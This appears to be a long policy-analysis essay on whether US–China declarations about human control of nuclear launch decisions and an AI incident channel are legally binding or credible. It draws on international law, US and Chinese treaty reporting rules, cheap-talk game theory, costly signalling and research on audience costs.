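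The International Law Commission (2006), the UN's body of legal experts, turned these cases and others into ten guiding principles. A declaration binds a state only if it shows a will to be bound and is "stated in clear and specific terms". Lawyers should interpret any doubtful terms narrowly. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make binding declarations, and other officials may be able to do so within their own fields. A government can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, but it can cite a fundamental change in circumstances as a reason to revoke it.

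The commission's commentary also mentions the parallel declarations that the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China, made in April 1995 on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons. Those states doubted that the declarations were binding, and the commission thought the content of the declarations justified their doubt.

### The Lima sentence

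The tests give a fairly clear result for Lima:

1. Could the speakers bind their countries? Yes, because Biden and Xi were both heads of state.
2. Did they undertake to do anything? Not in the published words: they only affirmed a "need". In the Bolivian case, ministers had reaffirmed "the need of continuing with the negotiations", and the Court found no obligation in that.
3. Were the terms specific? Only partly. Most people would know what a decision to use nuclear weapons is, but neither government defined "human control".
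4. Did the circumstances suggest a legal commitment? No. The sentence appeared in two unsigned summaries that were mostly about other subjects, and neither government indicated that publishing them would have legal effect.
5. Has either government since treated it as law? There is no public sign of this, and Sullivan did not claim in Lima that the agreement would bind Trump.

The sentence in the Lima readouts doesn't contain a promise. The best argument that it is binding anyway is that officials negotiated it for about a year and published nearly identical versions, and Sullivan called the result an agreement. That makes the case for the Lima readouts stronger than the case for the 1986 communiqués, but it mainly shows that the governments agreed on the wording.

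### The incident channel

The September text is stronger on the second test, because "agreed to establish" is a promise to act. Under the State Department's guidance on non-binding documents, American drafters should also avoid "agree", "shall" and "undertake" because these words suggest a treaty. A lawyer arguing that the promise was binding could begin with the word "agreed", and could add that the Doha minutes were also a list of agreed points.

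The argument is weaker on the other tests. Nobody appears to have signed a common text, and officials still had to settle when the channel would open and what it would cover. In the Aegean case, the Court took planned expert talks as a sign that the governments had not yet committed themselves. The missing terms and the press-release format together make a legal commitment unlikely, though the format alone would not rule one out.

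Even if a court found an obligation, it would probably interpret it narrowly. At most, the two governments would have to negotiate in good faith over setting up the channel. The International Court of Justice pointed out in the Bolivian case that a duty to negotiate doesn't generally imply a duty to reach an agreement.

Officials could make the channel binding when they write its operating rules. They would need a signed text in which each side "shall" notify the other of defined incidents within a stated time, preferably with a date of entry into force. Registering the text with the UN would be further evidence that they intended it to be binding. To keep the channel non-binding, they could write the same procedures with "will" or "intends to" and state that the document creates no legal obligations. Duty officers could follow either version in the same way, so the choice would mostly matter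 when one side stopped complying.

### Could each statement bind its own government separately?

If the Lima readouts don't form a treaty, neither is likely to be a unilateral promise like France's, for two reasons. French officials described what France was going to do, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed a need. And as in Mali's case, nothing prevented the two governments, which were already negotiating with each other, from signing an ordinary agreement instead of publishing a sentence.

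The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to maintain human control is a better candidate because it is a public statement about future conduct. It probably isn't binding either, since its terms are vague and the three governments presented it as existing policy. If a court did hold it binding, the United States would have a legal duty that China did not, and that duty would not depend on what China did.

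The incident channel is harder to treat as a pair of unilateral promises, because neither government can establish a two-way line alone. Under the American rules on international agreements, officials should check whether a commitment like this is "truly unilateral" or part of a larger bilateral set.

Bessent's account of Shenzhen is the least likely of these statements to be binding. A treasury secretary has no obvious authority to bind the United States on military operations, although he could report what a president had agreed. An unwritten agreement between Trump and Xi could in principle be binding, but the Court requires "compelling" evidence of a tacit agreement, and three different descriptions from one official would hardly provide it.

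These arguments are unlikely to come before a judge. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. In practice, the statements' legal status affects what each government can accuse the other of and what it can lawfully do in response.

### What American law requires

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress international agreements other than treaties. For most of that time the State Department did not apply the act to political declarations; its regulations excluded non-binding commitments (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The scholarly note *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* describes this exclusion as a potentially large loophole. Congress amended the act in late 2022, and the new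 duties took effect in September 2023. In October 2023 the State Department (2023) published rules extending the act to "qualifying non-binding" instruments.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a non-binding instrument qualifies for reporting if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. Relevant factors include whether it begins an important new initiative with another country and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. The Lima sentence and the September outcomes both seem to qualify on those grounds.

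But there are two large exceptions. One is that officials usually don't have to send Congress the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials if the government publishes them within 30 days. The White House published its Lima readout and its September fact sheet almost immediately, so both probably qualify. This exception is sensible because members of Congress can read a fact sheet on the White House website.

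The other exception, which matters more for the future, excludes instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If Bessent's officials negotiated the operating rules of the incident channel, the text would probably have to go to Congress, but similar rules that the Pentagon concluded under its own authority would not. A written commitment to keep humans in military decisions would probably also be concluded under the Pentagon's authority, so Congress is least likely to receive the declarations that concern weapons most directly.

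The chair or the ranking member of either foreign affairs committee can also bring a non-binding instrument under the act by writing to the secretary of state. The ranking member leads the committee's minority party, so one of the two always belongs to a party other than the president's and can make such a request. They can't use it to obtain the exempt military and intelligence texts.

Whether an instrument is reported doesn't affect whether it is binding. A later president can abandon either declaration without asking Congress, giving China notice or announcing the change. Presidents have also withdrawn from formal treaties without a vote in Congress, but treaties often require several months' notice, which gives the other side time to object or prepare.

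### How China treats such texts

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties covers treaties, agreements and other documents "of the nature of a treaty or agreement". Like the international test, it puts a document's substance ahead of its title. A text that officials regard as a political consensus falls outside the law's procedure, and China doesn't appear to have a public reporting requirement like the American one. The September list of "deliverables and understandings" doesn't indicate that Chinese officials classed any item as a treaty.

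China has not always described declarations as merely political. It refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines began over the South China Sea, but it published a position paper arguing that its 2002 declaration with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was an agreement to settle such disputes only by negotiation. Such an agreement might have left the tribunal without jurisdiction. According to a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal rejected China's argument in 2015 and held that the declaration was a political agreement that the parties had not intended to be legally binding.

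China has also taken the opposite position. The 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty despite its name, and both governments ratified it and registered it with the UN. But in 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it a historical document that no longer had any practical significance.

Other governments share this habit. In 1982 the State Department's legal adviser told the Senate that the new US–China communiqué on arms sales to Taiwan was not an international agreement and imposed no legal obligations. Chinese officials have accused Washington of violating it ever since. Governments tend to treat a text as more binding when it restricts another government. The Lima sentence restricts both equally, which may be why neither has had much reason to argue about its status.

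### Why leave a declaration non-binding?

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), by the political scientist Charles Lipson, gives several reasons why governments choose informal agreements over treaties. They can reach an informal agreement faster, adapt it more easily to new circumstances, avoid ratification, and make their promises less visible.

Some of this fits the AI declarations well. Biden could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs in his last nine weeks in office. He could have signed a binding executive agreement without that vote, but it would have invited arguments about definitions that a single sentence avoided. Secrecy explains less, because the Lima sentence was useful mainly as a public statement by both governments. Secrecy matters more for the incident channel, since neither side will want to publish exactly which failures it would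 report.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat legalization as a matter of degree, which depends on how binding a commitment is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party to interpret it. Softer arrangements are easier to negotiate, require governments to give up less sovereignty, and let them learn about a problem before fixing the rules. Hard law makes promises more credible, which matters most when one side would gain a lot by cheating.

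On their account, the incident channel is a good candidate to start as a non-binding commitment. Nobody yet knows which AI incidents the two governments will find worth reporting, and a binding threshold written in 2026 could be out of date within a year. The principle in the Lima sentence, by contrast, is unlikely to need updating. But a binding version would need to define human control, and both governments would probably resist a precise definition that affected their launch procedures.

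Lipson accepts that informal promises are easy to abandon as well as easy to make. This matters little while both governments want to do what they have promised, as they seem to with human control over a nuclear launch. It would matter more if one of them came to believe that a machine's speed gave it a military advantage, because that is when the other would most want a firm commitment. A treaty might not hold in those circumstances either, but a government leaving one openly would at least have to announce its withdrawal.

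## When can a promise that costs nothing change what a rival does?

A declaration that creates no legal duty can still change what the other government does by changing what that government expects. Game theorists study this as cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) defines it as messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The Lima sentence fits this definition fairly well, unless breaking it would have hurt Biden or Xi.

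Whether cheap talk works depends mostly on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the harder job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

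Rivals usually fall between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still be informative, but only by reporting a broad range instead of an exact value. Exact claims fail because the listener discounts them and the sender inflates them to compensate.

Suppose the human role in a military's decisions runs from 0 (none) to 1 (total), with every value equally likely. The government wants its rival to think the figure is 0.1 higher than it is, to look careful, but not much higher, because that would make its forces look slow. It can't credibly report the exact figure, but it can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 0.3. The rival would then guess the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 if the figure is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. A government at exactly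 0.3 wants the rival to guess 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either report. A government below 0.3 would prefer the lower guess because the higher one exaggerates too much. If the government wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even this rough report would not be credible.

Vague terms such as "control" and "major" may therefore be the most specific language either government could use and still be believed. But negotiators also choose vague words when they can't agree on precise ones, and the theory doesn't help to tell the two cases apart.

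### Two tests and three games

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about what the speaker plans to do. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests.

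Suppose two states each choose whether to keep humans in a military decision (K) or automate it (A). The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed. Only the comparisons between the numbers matter.

| Game | Both keep K | It keeps K, rival automates | It automates, rival keeps K | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Assurance | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
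| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the shared-interest game, a state does better by choosing K whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival also chooses K, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Declaring K therefore only announces what the state would have done anyway.

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the state wants to do whatever its rival does. If it thinks the rival will keep K with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from keeping K and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from automating. Keeping K is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that is 60% confident in its rival expects 2.4 from K and 2.6 from A, so it automates. If a declaration raised its confidence to 70%, it would expect 2.8 from K and 2.7 from A, so it would keep humans in the decision. A declaration can therefore change conduct here, but only if it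 moves the state's confidence across the two-thirds threshold.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a promise doesn't change what either state does, because A is better for each state whatever the other does. A state that promises K has no reason to keep its word, and its rival has no reason to answer with K even if it believes the promise.

Governments don't know for certain which of these games their rival is playing. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* allows for this by dividing states into "doves" that always prefer peace, "hawks" that always prefer war, and "moderates" in between. These types correspond roughly to the three rows of the table. A declaration alone won't show which type a state is, because states in all three rows do better when their rival keeps K and so have a reason to promise K themselves.

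### Aumann's objection

The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even in the assurance game, a rival learns nothing from a promise, because honest and dishonest states would both make it. A state that has already decided to automate earns 3 if its rival keeps K and only 2 if its rival automates too, so it wants its rival to believe a false promise. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

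Governments have used conciliatory promises to mislead rivals. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes this as an insincere conciliatory strategy, because Hitler signed treaties he did not intend to respect.

Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Farrell had suggested earlier that whether it helps depends on when the speaker decides. If a state has already chosen A, its promise is worthless. If it speaks before choosing and expects its rival to believe it, K becomes its best choice, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3.

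Experiments give some support to both sides. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), students in Barcelona played for small sums, and one player in each pair sent a written message about what they intended to do. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), both players announced their intentions at the same time, which is closer to a mirrored declaration.

| Experiment | Game | Who announced | Promises to cooperate that players kept |
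|---|---|---|---|
| Charness | Assurance | One player, before choosing | 94% |
| Charness | Assurance | One player, after choosing | 57% |
| Charness | Prisoner's dilemma | One player, before choosing | About 10% |
| Clark and colleagues | Assurance, Aumann's objection doesn't apply | Both players | Over 96%, when both had promised |
| Clark and colleagues | Assurance, Aumann's objection applies | Both players | Under 50%, when both had promised |

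The last two rows are the most worrying for mirrored declarations. In the first game, the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did, so someone planning to play safe had nothing to gain by lying, and Aumann's objection didn't apply. In the second, a small change in the payoffs gave that player a reason to lie, and most promises failed. Announcements still raised the share of pairs who both cooperated from 5.5% to 18.5%, but they also raised the share in which only one player cooperated from 27% to 47%. In an arms race, that outcome leaves one state worse off for having trusted the other.

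Charness later ran the same payoffs with only one player sending a message, and senders kept 89% of their promises. Two simultaneous promises may be less persuasive than one, perhaps because each player suspects that the other is just saying what's expected. But Charness also used paper instead of computer messages and recruited different students, which could also explain the difference. Students playing for a few dollars are at best a rough guide to how governments behave.

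The results on timing seem more useful. Armies plan and buy weapons over many years, so a leader who promises human control may be speaking after the important choices have been made. A rival should give more weight to a declaration made before a government commits money to an automated system than to one made afterwards.

Baliga and Sjöström give a more theoretical reply to Aumann. In their model, almost every state would prefer that nobody arm, but a few would arm regardless. Slightly less aggressive states then arm as a precaution, which gives even less aggressive states a reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions this fear spreads until an arms race is certain, even though states that would arm regardless are very rare.

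Talk can stop the spread of arming. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, peaceful states and the very toughest states send friendly messages. Moderately tough states send hostile ones, which make the rival more likely to arm, because they want so much to know what the rival will do. A friendly message doesn't prove good intentions, since the toughest states send them too. But the moderately tough states, which are the most prone to panic, have identified themselves, and the chance of an arms race falls close to zero if the toughest states are rare enough.

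So a promise is informative only if some states would decline to make it. Suppose a government is 50% confident that its rival will keep K, and that every state planning K would promise to do so. If half of the states planning A would also make the promise, hearing it raises the government's confidence to two-thirds, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. If all of them would, its confidence stays at 50%.

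China's earlier refusals are therefore some evidence that its agreement in Lima was not automatic. But those refusals seem to have had little to do with wanting to automate a nuclear launch, so the agreement should have only slightly reassured Americans who had worried about Chinese intentions.

### Repeated play and the chance of detection

A promise can be worth keeping even in a prisoner's dilemma if governments deal with each other repeatedly, as they do. Suppose the two states play that game every round. Both keep K until one detects a breach by the other, and after that both automate permanently. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives the next round relative to the current one, and let *q* be the chance that its rival detects a breach in the round when it happens.

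1. By automating while its rival keeps K, a state earns 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1.
2. If its rival detects this, the state earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The loss is 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*).
3. Detection happens with probability *q*, so the expected loss is 2*qd*/(1 − *d*).
4. The state keeps its promise if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain: 2*qd*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1.
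5. Multiplying by (1 − *d*) gives 2*qd* ≥ 1 − *d*, and so *d* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

The condition is the same for a state that plans to cheat once and for one that plans to cheat until its rival notices.

If detection is certain, promises hold as long as *d* is at least 1/3, so even a fairly short-sighted government would comply. With a 10% chance of detection per round, *d* has to be at least about 0.83. With no chance of detection, promises never hold, because *d* would have to be 1 and any government gives the future at least slightly less weight than the present.

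Making breaches easier to detect can therefore make up for some impatience. If *d* is 0.7, a state will keep its promise when the chance of detection is at least 21% per round. In practice, the chance of detection would depend on what the states have promised and what inspectors could see.

Declarations have a role even though the threat of automation is what enforces restraint. Two states that automate every round are also in equilibrium, so they need a way to settle on restraint, the better equilibrium, and to agree on what counts as a breach. The Lima sentence helped the two sides settle on restraint for nuclear launch, but it did little to establish what would count as a breach because it didn't define human control.

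The formula makes promises look more effective than they are, for two reasons. It assumes that nobody mistakes an innocent act for a breach, although a false alarm would end cooperation for good. It also assumes that the states carry out the punishment, even though both would earn 3 a round instead of 1 if they forgave the breach and went back to K. The threat of punishment would do less to deter a state that expected to be forgiven.

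Aumann's objection also applies to these longer-term promises. Farrell and Rabin point out that when two firms agree to restrict output, a firm that plans to cheat would still like its competitor to accept the deal. They add that the offer would be self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if the firms had never cooperated. In the example here, the punishment doesn't do that, because a state that cheats in the first round and gets caught earns 4 in that round and 1 in each later round, whereas without any cooperation it would have earned 1 every round.

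Detection also limits how much a state can gain by cheating before the other reacts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that AI agreements that rely on verification would probably be more stable than the risk of sudden withdrawal suggests, because if one side left, the other could respond at once and the first would struggle to build a large lead.

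### Which game are the United States and China playing?

For the decision to launch nuclear weapons, the shared-interest game seems to fit best. The United States promised human control in 2022 without waiting for China, which suggests that it preferred K whatever China did. The evidence for China is thinner, though its defence ministry had backed human control of weapons in general before Lima. If this is right, the two governments were mostly stating preferences they already had in the Lima sentence.

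That could change if either government began to fear a surprise attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond. It might then want a machine that could retaliate without them, especially if it thought its rival was building one. The two governments would then be in an assurance game, and the Lima sentence would matter more than it does now.

Autonomous weapons are harder to classify. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, presents limits on lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does best if it builds them while its rival holds back, because it gains a decisive edge in the air. It does worst if it holds back alone, because the rival's drone swarms outmatch its aircraft. If both hold back, they keep rough parity with less risk of accidental escalation, and if neither does, they get an expensive and dangerous arms race. The reasons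 for these payoffs are plausible, but the payoffs are assumptions rather than measurements of what any government wants.

There is also a case for treating this as an assurance game. Commanders don't want weapons that misfire or start a war by accident, so a state might give up some autonomy in its weapons if it were confident that its rival had done the same. The public record fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country joined the A Coruña declaration on military AI, which suggests that neither wants to restrict itself alone. That would rule out a game of shared interest, but not one of assurance. The strongest evidence for assurance would be a government cancelling or limiting a useful weapon after getting good information that its rival had done so. Until something like that happens, it seems safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma and to treat Bessent's account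 of Shenzhen as weak evidence about future conduct.

In the race to build stronger AI models, K means holding back development and A means pressing ahead. Scholars disagree about which game describes this race. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, because it could provoke a war, produce a system nobody controls, or disrupt a country's own politics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), partly by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation. That change is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and someone who kept a lower value could still conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

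The answer depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players earn 2 points each per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both are careful, so they would both prefer to race if there were no risk of disaster. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual care is therefore better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%, and even then each player earns more in any single round by being unsafe.

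*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) identifies four possible situations instead of three. If both governments think losing control of superintelligence would be catastrophic enough, they pause without needing assurances. If they think it would be somewhat less catastrophic, they may be in an assurance game, where each wants to pause only if the other does. If they fear a rival's victory more than a disaster, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In the fourth situation, the leader prefers to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake. Matching declarations would be particularly misleading then, because the two governments would be making the same promise with opposite incentives.

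In 2026, Trump rejected strong AI rules and the US tightened chip controls, which looks more like racing than an attempt to reassure China. China's policy is harder to read because it calls for human control but also aims to lead the world in AI. An unverified promise by either government to slow down would therefore have little credibility, though this evidence doesn't show what either would do if it were confident that the other would stop.

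Repeated play may not keep such a promise credible for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development that each country could secretly break. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up with the leader, and the less time the other country has to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.74 months two years later. Deterring cheating therefore requires both countries to spend more and more on monitoring, until the cost exceeds what they gain from the agreement.

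With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. The detection formula above has no such time limit because it treats every round as the same. A pause that both countries would honour in its first year might need much better monitoring to last through a third.

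### Building trust through costly first steps

If words alone don't build enough trust, a government can take a step that a less trustworthy one would be unwilling to imitate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd develops this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), using the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West as an example. Kydd finds that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

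*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a version of the model in which two states choose twice whether to cooperate or compete, first over an issue that can be smaller or larger and then over the main issue. A trustworthy state earns 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival. For an untrustworthy state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either type earns 0 if neither state cooperates and loses 1 if its rival exploits it.

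Let *t* be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, and let *s* be the size of the first issue relative to the main one. An untrustworthy state that pretends to be cooperative gives up *s* in the first round for a chance *t* of gaining 2 by exploiting a trusting rival in the second. It won't pretend if *s* is at least 2*t*. For a trustworthy state, cooperating first gains *s* with probability *t* and loses *s* with probability 1 − *t*, but also makes possible later cooperation worth 2*t* on average. It will cooperate first if *s*(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*.

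If trust is one in three, the first issue has to be between two-thirds and twice the size of the main one. If trust is one in ten, it has to be between a fifth and a quarter of the size. Lower trust calls for a smaller first issue and leaves much less room for error in choosing one.

The model also depends on Kydd's condition about risk, which the payoffs in the earlier table don't meet. In that table, a state in the assurance game loses more by keeping K alone than a state in the prisoner's dilemma does, relative to what each gains from mutual restraint. With those payoffs, no first step would fully separate the two kinds of state if trust were below 4/9.

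Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly students, and found that the mechanism worked, but less well than the theory predicts. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most often after first steps of intermediate size. But when initial trust was one in three, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate on the main issue even after such steps. Initial trust affected cooperation more than it would have among perfectly rational players, so a well-chosen first step probably won't be enough to get two governments as suspicious of each other as those of the US and China to cooperate.

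By this standard, the Lima sentence revealed little about intentions, since an untrustworthy government could have accepted it just as easily. An honest report through the incident channel would reveal more, because a government that wanted to hide its failures would be reluctant to make one. Reporting a minor incident that the other side would have discovered anyway would prove little, but either government might consider a weakness in a military system too risky to report. The most useful early reports are probably about civilian failures serious enough to be awkward that the other side might otherwise have missed.

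## Would either leader pay a price for breaking the promise?

Either leader would probably lose little by breaking the promise. A promise is easier to believe when the speaker would suffer for going back on it. Political scientists call the political part of that suffering an audience cost, meaning what a leader loses with people at home or abroad by breaking a public commitment. Neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen seems to have exposed anyone to much of an audience cost. Most of the research on audience costs concerns threats to fight, so it applies only partly to promises of restraint.

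### How public words can tie a leader's hands

The idea comes from a model of international crises in James Fearon's 1994 paper *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who cares little about the issue will want to back down early, while that cost is low, so staying in gives the rival credible evidence that a leader cares about the issue.

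Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders tie their hands when they say something that will hurt them later if they don't follow through, as a president would by swearing on television that no machine will ever launch a nuclear weapon. They sink costs when they bear the cost at once, for example by mobilising troops or spending billions to replace automated equipment.

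Tied hands change what the leader wants to do after the signal, because breaking the promise now carries a larger penalty. Sunk costs don't, because the money is gone whether or not the leader keeps the promise. They can only show what kind of government was willing to spend it.

### What happens to presidents who break their word

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence, using a survey experiment on more than a thousand American adults. Respondents read about a country invading its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The outcome was the same, but the president's rating was 16 percentage points worse after the empty threat. The penalty was larger when he had escalated further before backing down.

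That comparison mixes two effects, because the second president had both threatened a war and broken his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated them by including a president who made the threat and carried it out. If this president is less popular than one who never made a threat, part of the penalty is for belligerence and only the rest is for inconsistency. They concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the audience cost varies considerably depending on who the leader's supporters are. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticizes earlier survey scenarios on similar grounds and questions whether concern for the nation's reputation is why voters punish empty threats.

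Tomz's 16-point figure is hard to apply to AI. A promise to keep humans in control is not a threat, so a leader who broke it would face only the penalty for inconsistency.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) is the closest test of a broken promise of restraint. The experiment gave 2,226 Americans recruited online a similar invasion story and varied what the president said, what he did, and whether he cited new information to justify changing course.

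| What the president said | What he did | Reason for changing course | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | None given | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | No change | 53% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
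| The US would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same action in the end. The penalty was 22 points for breaking a threat (51% against 29%) and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out (53% against 41%). The 12-point estimate is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 19.

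Voters do punish broken promises of restraint, but apparently only about half as much as empty threats. When the president said that new information had shown intervention to be in the national interest, and military experts agreed, the penalty fell to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A president who automated part of a weapon system would almost certainly offer a similar excuse, most likely that the other side had done it first.

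Levy and colleagues suggest that the promise's vagueness may explain some of the gap. Leaders usually specify what will trigger a threat, but a promise to "stay out" includes no such trigger, and respondents may have understood it as "for now". The Lima sentence is just as vague, so voters would struggle to tell when a president had broken it.

### Do voters care about the promise or the policy?

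A president might lose public support over an unpopular policy whether or not he had promised to avoid it. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, used a survey experiment about trade agreements to try to separate disapproval of the policy from disapproval of the broken promise. People who already had a view on the trade policy reacted little to learning that their leader had broken an agreement, while people without one reacted more strongly. The issue also matters. Casler and Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, found that Americans disapproved of a president for threatening tariffs but generally supported backing down, so there was little sign in that case that they punished inconsistency.

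This suggests that the declaration adds little for nuclear weapons, because most Americans would presumably be horrified to learn that a president had let software decide on a launch, with or without the Lima declaration. Many people have no firm view on autonomous drones, so a broken promise could matter more there. But those who do may favor weapons that keep American soldiers out of danger.

Voters' reactions could also depend on whom the broken promise wrongs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which found that audience costs could make assurances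 credible. Both positions could be right if voters generally dislike broken assurances but forgive those that benefit their country. Levy's experiment can't settle whether they do, because it didn't include a rival as the injured party.

### The objection from history

Surveys tell respondents exactly what the president promised and did, but real leaders seldom make either so clear. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders thought it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously. The public cared more about the substance of policy than about whether words and deeds matched, and it cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats did not seem to think in terms of audience costs either.

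The historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly found no evidence of audience costs in the dozen great-power crises he studied, according to the Wikipedia entry *Audience cost*.

If leaders expect heavy punishment for breaking a commitment, they will avoid making commitments they might break, so historians would rarely see a leader punished. A lack of punished leaders is therefore consistent with both the theory of audience costs and its critics' view. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) tries to avoid this problem by estimating each country's audience costs from a model of how disputes begin and develop. It finds that they vary with press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries.

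But Snyder and Borghard's first point still holds despite the reply, and it describes the AI declarations well. However much voters might punish a leader for breaking a clear promise, neither leader made one in Lima.

### Who could punish a Chinese leader?

Xi might face audience costs even though he doesn't face elections. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats can face them when elites have a motive to punish the leader and can coordinate to do so, and when foreign governments can see that this might happen. Her statistical analysis of military disputes found that democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies. The main exceptions were personalist regimes, where one leader controls the careers of the people who might remove him.

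China fitted Weeks's description of a system with powerful elites better in 2008 than it does now. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled General He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces, along with eight other senior officers. Elites may still be able to constrain Xi, but a foreign government would struggle to see how, and Weeks argues that the promise gains credibility only if that government can see the constraint.

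Pressure could also come from ordinary people. Jessica Chen Weiss, who studies Chinese nationalism, argues that the Chinese government sends a signal by allowing or stopping protests against foreign countries. Allowing them shows resolve, because crowds are risky to disperse and may turn on the government. Stopping them shows a readiness to compromise, because the government accepts some anger at home. The government let protesters gather in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented protests in 2001, after the Hainan collision.

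No one in China is protesting about human control of AI, so the government has no protests to restrain. If nationalists took an interest in the issue, they would probably be angrier about a concession to Washington than about their government secretly going back on one.

Survey experiments have found that the Chinese public notices inconsistency. In two experiments on territorial and maritime disputes that Weiss and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats even when the government didn't act on them. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about an imagined crisis over disputed islands. Backing down was unpopular, but the government could reduce disapproval by, for example, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country or accepting UN mediation.

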